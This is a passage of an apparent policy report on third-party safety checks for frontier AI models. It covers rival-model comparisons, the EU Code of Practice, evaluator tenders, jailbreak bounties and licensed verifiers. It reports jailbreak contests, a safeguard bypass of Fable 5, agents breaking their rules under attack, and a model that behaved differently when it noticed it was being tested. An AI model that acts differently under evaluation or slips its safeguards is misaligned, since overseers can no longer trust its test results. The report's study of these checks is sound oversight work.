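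| Developer | What a rival's release can affect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards required in one area of risk | Must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable; whether security is adequate | One consideration among several |
| Anthropic | Whether to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Must explain the comparison; board and Trust must approve if it plays a major role |
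| Meta | Which risks to expect and which tests to run | Release still depends on Meta's assessment of the remaining risk |

None of these clauses requires an outsider to confirm before the release that the two models are comparable. A developer could sincerely believe its model is no more dangerous than a rival's and be wrong about either model.

### The EU's similarity test

The Code of Practice has a much stricter version of comparison. Its exception for "similarly safe or safer" models applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks and not for biological weapons. Samwald and colleagues set conditions that amount to the following:

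1. The reference model is safe enough to serve as one. Either it went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
2. The developer can see enough of the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
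3. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
4. The new model scores no higher on any relevant, up-to-date benchmark. The developer may ignore a negligible margin of error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
5. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable grounds, would lead the developer to expect materially more risk from the new one.

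The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for whatever it doesn't know about the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

The condition that the reference model be safe has a gap, because a model can qualify by age without anyone having assessed it under the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the AI Act's rules. The gap is smaller at the frontier, because the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025 and would fail the benchmark condition against a reference model that old.

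The visibility condition rules out most rivals' models. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing enough about its own models and about any model for which it has all the information needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally have the parameters of each other's models. Without them, it would be hard for a developer to show that it knew enough about a rival's closed model. It can send prompts to the public version, but it usually can't turn off the filters, so when an attack fails, it can't tell whether the model was incapable of helping or a filter stopped it. It also doesn't know what the rival has recently changed.

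A rival's model is easier to examine if its parameters can be downloaded. However, if it was released after the Code, it still needs a full assessment and a report to the AI Office, and a developer outside the Code may never have produced either. Even with the parameters, another company might not know enough about how the model was trained.

The Code therefore reverses the logic of Google's and OpenAI's clauses. Under those clauses, a developer can best justify a release by pointing to a rival with a dangerous model and poor safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk then looks small. Under the Code, such a rival can't be used to justify a release, since its risks would hardly be acceptable. Google's comparison tests whether a release makes a bad situation worse, while the Code's tests whether an earlier finding of acceptable risk also covers a slightly different model, which is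 much closer to evidence that the new model is safe.

In practice, the test works best when one company makes all the models being compared. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little left to do specifically for them. This is sensible, because repeating every test on a weaker model would take evaluators' time away from the model that most needs testing.

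But a developer can't use the test for a model that goes beyond all earlier ones, and these are often the models whose release worries outsiders most. OpenAI noted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated the models before Astra no higher than High for cyber capability, so none of them could have been a reference for Astra's cyber risk.

Developers have good reasons to want similar status. It spares them outside tests before release and the duty to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, including to a version with the fewest safeguards and to any written reasoning the model produces. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it also exempts them from publishing summaries of the safety framework and the model report. OpenAI treats similar status as one of three grounds for leaving a report unchanged at its six-monthly review. If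 a developer claims the status wrongly, the public loses several sources of evidence at once, and the AI Office is the only outsider sure to see the justification.

### How small increases add up

Even careful comparisons can let risk rise gradually. Suppose a developer may release any model whose risk is at most 3% higher than that of the model before it. One such increase would draw little objection, but if ten releases in a row use the whole allowance, the last has 34% more risk than the original model (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). After 24 such releases the risk has doubled, even though every model passed its comparison.

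This ratchet can operate without anyone cheating, because tests are too imprecise to detect small steps. If the old model gets 50% of the questions right on a 500-question test, a 3% improvement would take the new model to 51.5%. If the two runs are independent, chance alone produces a typical difference of about 3.2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss that 1.5-point improvement. A developer could honestly report "no significant difference" ten times in a row.

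The Code largely prevents this. The reference model must predate the Code or have had the full assessment. Suppose model A had the full assessment, and model B was released with only part of it because it was similar to A. The developer of model C then can't use B as the reference and has to compare C with A. Under the 3% rule, C could be at most 3% riskier than A, and the same limit would apply to the tenth model in the series, so the increases in risk would not compound.

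This depends on reading "full" strictly. The strict reading is more natural, though a developer might argue that B completed the process by doing everything the Code required of it. According to Samwald and colleagues, when a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the full assessment it had skipped. If B had already finished the process, there would be no parts left to complete. Still, B can stay on the market for those six months based on a comparison that no longer holds.

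Google DeepMind similarly compares each new version of its own models with the last version it assessed for dangerous capabilities, rather than just the last one it released. Small updates should therefore trigger a fresh assessment once their combined change is large enough.

Companies have no fixed baseline when they compare their safeguards with each other's. If one developer loosens its filter, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite the second. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows this weakening, and if every company kept the same promise, none could start it by undercutting the rest. But the promise binds only OpenAI, so a rival with no such rule can copy OpenAI's new, lower standard or go below it. The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023 don't prevent this, because they determine how dangerous a model is without safeguards,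 not how strong its safeguards must be.

Accepted risk can also ratchet up through full assessments. Under the Code, the developer defines what level of risk is acceptable, and each new assessment creates a new potential reference model. If the acceptable level rises by 3% with every major release, the result is the same 34% increase. A check on similarity can't detect this, so someone would have to compare the developer's standards over several years.

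### When one more model adds risk

The argument from marginal risk is strongest when the existing model has no working safeguards and anyone can download it, because an attacker can then already do whatever that model makes possible. But most leading models have safeguards that stop at least some attackers. When the comparison is with one of these models, the argument depends on an assumption that its supporters seldom state.

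A new model can almost double an attacker's chance of success even if its safeguards score the same in testing as an existing model's. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of jailbreaking each model. If exactly the same tricks work on both, the attacker's overall chance of success remains 10%. If the two models fail independently, the chance of jailbreaking at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With ten such models, it is 65%.

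The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because developers use similar methods and some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. But shared weaknesses bring a different danger. If hospitals, banks and software firms rely on five models with the same flaw, whoever finds it can attack all of them at once, and switching to another of the five offers no protection. Each of those models could have passed a comparison with the one before. An outsider would need to know how the models fail, as well as how often, to judge whether a release adds much risk.

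The number of users matters too. Suppose a type of model causes one serious accident a year for every 10 million users. A model with 5 million users would cause one every two years, while an equally safe model with 500 million users would cause 50 a year. The argument from marginal risk still works fairly well for determined criminals, who would have found the smaller product anyway. It works much less well for impulsive misuse, manipulation and accidents, all of which probably grow with use. But if the new model only takes customers from an equally risky rival, total harm might not change.

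Samwald and colleagues list the number of users as a possible source of large-scale risk. A developer that took the condition on known differences seriously would therefore have to ask whether it was about to release a similar model to a hundred times as many people, a difference that no capability benchmark would reveal.

### Whether scores are comparable between companies

All these comparisons require someone to measure two companies' models on the same scale. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, shows how well a large developer can do this. Meta compared its model Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on dozens of tests, and was unusually open about where the comparison failed.

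Claude has no scores on any of the ten general tests of chemical and biological ability because it refused too many of the questions. On tests of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away secrets, Meta used three open models for comparison because the closed ones refused. This is a problem for rival comparison because the better a company protects its model, the less its competitors can find out about what the model could do. The easiest models to use as a reference are therefore those with the weakest safeguards.

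Some of the other figures came from different versions of a test. In one set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of 40 tasks, while Claude's 93.0% came from Anthropic's own report and covered only 37 of them. This mismatch doesn't matter, because Claude would still have scored about 86% if it had failed all three missing tasks. In a harder test of cyberattack scenarios, Muse Spark scored zero on ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4 scored 11% on an earlier version with eleven. It is much less clear what that difference means.

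A score can also be too high because a model has seen the answers. On a set of machine-learning competitions, Claude scored 52.0 and Gemini 40.7, against 15.8 for Meta's Muse Spark. Meta reviewed some of the attempts and found that both rivals seemed to recall winning solutions. A developer that used either as a reference could conclude too readily that its own model was weaker, because the rival's score may partly reflect remembered solutions.

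The Code's benchmark condition would be demanding, as the biology and chemistry results show. Under the Code, every relevant score must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Muse Spark outscored GPT-5.4 on seven of the ten tests, three times by more than four points, and scored lower on the other three. On these figures, GPT-5.4 would be a doubtful reference for Muse Spark even if Meta had all its parameters, although many people would call the two models roughly equal.

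How a model compares also depends heavily on which rival and which test the developer chooses. When automated attackers tried to get help with cybercrime, they succeeded 9.0% of the time with Muse Spark and between 31.7% and 59.0% with its rivals. On a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, Muse Spark complied in 26.0% of cases, compared with 8.2% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 21.6% for Gemini. Meta published both results, but a less candid company could have published only the favorable one without misstating any number.

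Equal scores can mean different things if one model is better at noticing that it is being tested. Apollo Research told Meta that Muse Spark showed this awareness at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Meta found signs that it changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three was about dangerous capabilities. That is fairly reassuring about the release, but a reason for caution about close comparisons of behaviour.

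Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards was probably at the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and it added safeguards until it considered the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It based its decision on this judgement rather than on the model being no worse than its rivals. The comparisons with other models gave context to the judgement but could not have replaced it.

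When a high score brings prestige, developers have a reason to keep testing until they get one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them.

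Picking the best of many noisy results quickly inflates the score. If chance typically moves a rating by about 10 points, the top score among 27 equally good versions will on average be about 20 points too high. The organisation behind the leaderboard replied that the study contained factual errors, that every developer could submit models for private testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more. This may answer the complaint about fairness between companies, but it doesn't remove the inflation. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, whereas a safety comparison would measure danger. The developer would then want a low score, and picking the lowest of many results would make its model look safer than it is.

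One remedy is for rivals to test each other's models with permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each also relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests, which reduced the problem of missing results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

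Both companies published some results that were unfavourable to their own models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Which is safer depends on whether a wrong answer or no answer does more harm, so a single ranking would have hidden this trade-off. OpenAI also warned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. The models tested were already public, so the results couldn't have affected the decisions to release them.

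A government can run the same tests on every company's models without having a product of its own to sell. In September 2025, the American agency CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. CAISI may have wanted the American models to do well, but the gap in safeguards was very large. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models were also generally less capable, so a comparison of capabilities alone would have made them look safer.

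## The view that open bidding makes checks credible

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or whichever one is available before the launch. Outsiders would not know who else could have done the work or what terms the developer offered. Supporters of open bidding want the developer, or preferably a government, to advertise the job so that any qualified party can bid.

Open bidding would make some excuses much easier to test. If a company says it could find nobody competent, a competent evaluator who answered the advertisement can contradict it. Open calls also reach people the company wouldn't have thought to ask, some of whom may know attacks that the usual testers don't. Over several years, regular contracts would give new organisations a reason to hire specialists and build secure facilities, so there would be more evaluators to choose from.

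More bidders make a check stricter only if whoever chooses the winner wants a strict one. Suppose that evaluators' chances of catching an unsafe release are spread evenly between 20% and 80%. A developer that wants leniency could pick an evaluator with a 40% chance, on average, from two candidates, and one with a 26% chance from nine. A regulator that wants strictness could pick one with a 60% chance from two candidates, and one with a 74% chance from nine. An open call therefore helps most when someone other than the developer picks the winner.

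### Public calls and tenders

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to search for outside evaluators before going without them, but lets it choose how to search. A public call of 20 business days is only one example, and Samwald and colleagues would also allow other methods, perhaps writing privately to a few organisations. A public call is better evidence of a search because everyone can read its terms and any evaluator the developer turns down can complain.

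How much an unanswered call proves depends on what the developer offered. Suppose that five organisations in the world are qualified. If the terms are fair and each has a 30% chance of being free and interested, the chance that none applies is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the developer offers little money, restricted access and no right to publish, each might have only a 5% chance of applying, and the chance that none applies rises to 77%. The AI Office should therefore look at the budget, the access and the publication terms before accepting that no evaluator was available.

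The dates of an open call also matter. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a four-week call followed by four weeks of testing would take eight weeks, even with no delay in signing a contract. If a developer opened such a call a month before launch, no evaluator who answered could finish in time. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to search early and to promptly notify the evaluators they identify.

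Developers also have a good deal of freedom to reject applicants as unqualified. The Code requires significant expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as significant. In June 2026, almost a year after the Code came out, the European AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence it should expect (*Call for participants*, 2026). A detailed public standard would help a rejected applicant show that it was qualified. The Office could also forward every developer's call to its Network of Evaluators, which is made up of people and organisations that joined through two earlier workshops.

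A regulator can avoid having developers choose their own examiners by running the competition itself. The AI Office did this in 2025 with a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, such as damage to democracy. The sixth is for software and infrastructure to test AI agents.

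Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors will hold workshops on each risk to work out how a model might cause harm and what thresholds should cause concern. They will also build tests that only the Commission can see, so developers can't train their models to pass them. The Office can also ask for more complicated studies, including adversarial testing and experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

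Bids were due on 25 August 2025, as Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together with SecureBio and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management. Their subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do adversarial testing as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, leads the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. Its project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

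The tender gives the regulator some expertise of its own and a set of private tests, but it could not pay for a deep audit of every major release. If its six lots were equal and each lasted three years, each would get about €500,000 a year, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect one audit at their lowest assurance level to cost.

The competition was also less open than it might appear. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post by an adviser on tenders, said that organisations with fewer than 15 people would need a partner to apply, and that any bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. Both requirements are sensible if the buyer wants a contractor that can finish a three-year job, but they exclude the small new groups that open bidding is supposed to discover, unless a larger organisation partners with them.

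The number of bids for UK AISI's evaluation contracts has varied widely. In 2024, four bidders competed for a £400,000 contract to build automated tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice on the British government's procurement service. Deloitte won. Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records that Deloitte later beat two other bidders to a £950,000 contract for further work in the same field. But a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the winner as Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, and the criteria as 70% quality, 20% price and 10% social value.

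The gap between 18 bids for cyber and only three or four for biology may partly reflect how many British organisations can evaluate each risk, but the cyber contract was also worth over five times as much as the larger biology one. A low number of bids might reflect a shortage of experts, a small budget, a short deadline or a belief that the buyer already has a favourite. The buyer could find out at little expense by asking qualified organisations why they didn't bid.

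Sometimes there is only one bid because nobody else had the chance to make one. In October 2025, the British government paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's methods of assessing risk. Find Tender's *Justification* (2025) records one bid, but the government had not advertised the work because, it said, only one supplier was technically able to do it. The government may have been right, but a single bid for unadvertised work is not evidence that no other supplier could have done it.

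### Bounties and jailbreak contests

In a bounty, the developer offers a prize for breaking its safeguards and pays only those who succeed. Far more people can take part than in a tender, because they don't need to win a contract before they start. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever carries it out, so the developer doesn't need to judge the attacker's qualifications.

Anthropic has run both a closed and an open contest. It first invited people to attack a prototype of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of dangerous questions. According to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic developed a version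 that refused far fewer.

In February 2025, Anthropic put its defences online for a week and let anyone try to get through eight levels of forbidden questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

The two contests didn't test identical defences, so their results can't show that opening the second one to the public caused the different outcome. But someone who heard only about the first might have thought the general approach was close to unbreakable, and the public contest showed within days that it wasn't. It was also cheap, at $55,000 for 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour.

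OpenAI has offered larger prizes to a more restricted group. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 to the first person to get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 for doing it with several prompts. It offered the same prizes for GPT-5 later that summer. OpenAI vetted the applicants, which is reasonable when success means obtaining dangerous biological information, and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. As a result, the public depends on OpenAI to learn how many people tried, how long they spent and what they found.

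Even if a company truthfully announces that nobody claimed its prize, outsiders learn very little unless they know how many people took part. In Anthropic's public contest, 339 people found one universal jailbreak. If each participant in a similar contest had a 1-in-339 chance of finding one, 50 people would have a 14% chance of finding it, and 1,000 people would have a 95% chance. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model has a weakness of this kind. That estimate would fall only to 46% if 50 people found nothing, but to 5% if 1,000 people found nothing.

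The size of the prize affects who takes part and how hard they try. A specialist who thinks they have a 5% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $1,250 on average. If the attempt takes two weeks of full-time work, that is about $16 an hour, far less than most experts could earn elsewhere. Some will do it anyway for the reputation or out of curiosity. But someone who already has a working jailbreak and could sell it to criminals for $200,000 has little financial reason to hand it over for $25,000.

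In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), the computer scientist Stuart Schechter suggested that a company offer a prize for breaking its product and keep raising the reward until somebody claims it, say from $25,000 to $50,000 and then $100,000. The amount on offer gives outsiders a rough idea of how hard the product is to break, since anyone who could break it for less would have good reason to come forward. This works only if capable people know about the prize, trust the company to pay and can't get more for the flaw elsewhere. A prize for jailbreaks would also need a clear definition of a serious jailbreak.

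A single contest can expose several companies' models to the same attackers, which gives a fairer comparison than most tests developers run on their rivals' models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition against 22 AI agents built on frontier models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. These results give outsiders much better evidence than an unclaimed prize does, because they show how much effort a successful attack takes.

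Anthropic's most recent programme came after outsiders had already found a problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and restored it on 1 July with an improved filter, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so this bypass probably added little danger.

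When it relaunched Fable 5, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies. Anyone who finds a possible cyber jailbreak in the model can submit it for review. Anthropic specified no prize or minimum effort in the announcement. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. This is limited evidence of the model's security because, although expert testers were still working on it, the public had been able to use it for only three days.

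Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and this could make bounties easier to interpret. The draft scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find out about it

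With such a scale, a company could report that a contest had produced 30 minor jailbreaks and no severe ones, instead of announcing only that its safeguards had held. The first score needs care because it is another measure of marginal risk. A jailbreak would score as less severe whenever a rival released a more dangerous model, even though the jailbreak itself had not changed.

Even an excellent bounty tests only one of the claims behind a release, that the safeguards hold. The GPT-5 bounty and the HackerOne programme both began after the models were public, so they could lead to better filters but not affect the original decision to release. A developer could instead run a contest before launch with a few hundred vetted people, though that would increase the risk of leaks.

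### Markets of licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more permanent kind of competition in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government would decide what AI companies must achieve, and private firms would compete to work out how.

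A legislature would first set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents. The government would then license private regulators that could show a credible way of achieving it. Every AI company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. Each regulator would write its own detailed requirements, inspect its clients and develop new methods of testing. The government would check whether those clients met the legislature's target, and could take away the regulator's licence if they didn't.

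Open bidding is attractive because it would give verifiers a reason to get better at checking. A verifier that invented a faster test for dangerous abilities could charge less, or win clients who wanted to launch sooner, without lowering the standard. It could also pay more than a government agency for scarce experts. If a new kind of model made last year's tests useless, the verifier could replace them without waiting for new legislation.

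This idea is much more ambitious than letting developers choose among auditors, because the public target is supposed to stop verifiers from competing by being lenient. Without it, developers would tend to favour the most lenient verifier, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government must supervise the verifiers closely. The government would also need several verifiers, since it could hardly withdraw the licence of the only firm able to do the work.

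This view depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. It can with self-driving cars, because accidents are fairly common and the police record them. But the worst risks from frontier models are catastrophes that may never have happened before. Suppose the government will tolerate one such catastrophe per 100 years of a developer's operation, but a careless verifier's clients would cause them at five times that rate. If five developers used that verifier for three years, there would still be a 47% chance that no catastrophe occurred. The verifier would then have a perfect record, and its low prices might meanwhile have driven more careful competitors out of business.

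The government could use substitutes, such as near misses or the number of hours it takes experts to break a model's safeguards. These are easier to count, but each is useful only to the extent that it predicts the harm people fear. A more direct method would be to test the verifiers by giving them models with planted faults, mixed in with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the faults they caught. Outsiders would then know how often a verifier missed a planted fault and could judge how far to trust its approval. The estimate would be too favourable if real faults were harder to find than planted ones.

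American legislators have drafted bills based on licensed verifiers, but the proposal doesn't depend on any one country. In an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Clark and Hadfield suggested that several governments could license the same verifiers. A developer would then need to satisfy one demanding examiner instead of a different one in each country. This convenience would benefit Clark's company and its rivals, so in any version it matters whether the governments set the target themselves or leave developers to negotiate it.

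### When few can bid and the launch is close

Open competitions are slow. UK AISI's call for chemistry and biology evaluations appeared on 13 August 2024, and bids were due a month later, according to Find Tender's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024). The government concluded the contract with Deloitte on 10 February 2025, almost six months after the call. No procurement process could fit into the four business days that SecureBio had with Astra, and a developer that announced one that late would only create a record of having tried.

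It makes more sense to hold the competition long before anyone knows which model will need checking. The British cyber contract and the first of Deloitte's two contracts both went through a standing government purchasing system for AI suppliers, and the EU's contractors will be available for three years. A regulator could go further by approving a list of evaluators in advance and picking one at random for each release. In the earlier example, where evaluators' chances of catching an unsafe release ranged from 20% to 80%, a random pick would give a 50% chance on average. That is lower than if the regulator chose the strictest evaluator, but far higher than the 26% expected if the developer chose the most lenient of nine.

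Secrecy is harder to deal with, because bidders need to know roughly what a model can do to price the work and assemble the right team, but a public call with that information would tell rivals what the developer was about to release. The developer could publish a vague description and give the details only to shortlisted bidders who had signed confidentiality agreements. But outsiders would then be unable to judge whether the terms were fair, and letting them do so is the main advantage of a public call. A standing list helps here too, because its members can agree to confidentiality and pass security checks before the developer has anything to keep secret.

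Open bidding can only choose among evaluators that already exist. According to SecureBio (2026), SecureBio has worked on both Astra and Anthropic's August risk report, is in the consortium that advises the AI Office on biological risks, and had earlier won a contract from CAISI. This is probably because its work is good and few organisations can do it. But if the same team helps a developer test a model and later helps the regulator assess it, anything the team misses the first time it is likely to miss again.

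Bidding can increase the number of evaluators over time if contracts are large and regular enough for organisations to hire staff before winning one. UK AISI's contract for cyber risks attracted 18 bidders, so drawing independent evaluators by lot might already be practical in that area. For biological risks, the draw would probably be between a handful of organisations, and the developer might already be working with several of them.

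## The view that only checks with legal force count

An evaluator who wins an open competition still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. The developer can also end the test early, or agree this year and refuse next year. People who want checks written into law see this as a flaw in every voluntary arrangement, because the evaluator has to bargain for the time and access a strict check requires.

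Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If the law only required developers to hire an evaluator, a developer could comply by giving one a weekend with a heavily restricted version of the model.

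In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts that most developers cooperate today. But he objects that they can stop whenever they like, which he says Americans would never tolerate in other industries that could endanger the public. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of staying in a voluntary scheme each year, the chance that all five remain after three years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The first to leave might also be the one that most needs checking.

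Developers have made a similar argument. When Anthropic endorsed California's law on frontier AI, it warned that without legal requirements, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. In June 2026, it asked Congress to make independent safety tests compulsory for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Compulsory tests reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because less careful developers have to take them too.

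Sexton also argues that the government still intervenes without a statute, but less predictably, as it did with its June directive against Fable 5. He wants every frontier model to face the same review before release, with as much of the explanation published as secrecy allows.

### The case for keeping checks voluntary

The White House would rather the industry policed itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official who argued that the companies have the most expertise and that, if they think the situation is so dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The companies do have the ability, but it is less clear that they have enough reason, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

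The argument from speed is stronger. A developer and an evaluator can agree on a new kind of test within days of seeing the need for one. Sexton concedes that frontier models appear every few months, while a government agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

Auditing expertise is scarce too. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A mandate would increase demand for audits much faster than anyone could train auditors, so developers might hire whoever was available. Every model would then have an audit, but some audits might not be informative.

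Mistakes also do more harm when a check has legal force. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, 100 of them unsafe, the stricter check failed 80 unsafe models and 90 safe ones. If the law banned every model that failed, it would block more safe models than unsafe ones. That could still be worthwhile if the unsafe ones were dangerous enough. With the weaker check, the law would block 15 unsafe models and 90 safe ones, which would be much harder to justify.

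Finally, a government with the power to block dangerous models might use it against a company it dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes this point in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He says that even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

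However, the voluntary system didn't keep the government from using its existing export-control powers to halt a model in June. The fear of political control is therefore a better argument for a statute that limits such powers than for having no statute. The arguments from speed and expertise are harder to answer, because careful drafting can't increase the number of evaluators.

### What the rules require as of December 2026

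As of 2 December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main instruments differ most in who can stop a model's release.

| Instrument | Status | Who can stop a model under it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, but developers take part voluntarily | Nobody | None specified |
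| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | The developer | Whatever persuades it |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee; a rewrite is under way | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Discussion draft, under revision | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Proof of imminent, very large-scale harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | None specified |
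| EU AI Act | In force; its Code of Practice is voluntary | The European Commission | Whatever makes the step "necessary and appropriate" |

### The order, CAISI and the accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), after the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

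The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though a single day would also comply with the order. The threshold depends on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or any other requirement for approval before release. If the tests alarmed officials, they could try to persuade the developer to wait, but they would need some other law to force it to wait.

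CAISI tests models that developers choose to submit, and it has no power to block their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably abolish it unless Congress writes it into law.

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too little for systematic testing. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost $1 million or more, so the entire budget would pay for at most 15. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI judges models itself or supervises private verifiers. He takes that figure from the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of the House legislation.

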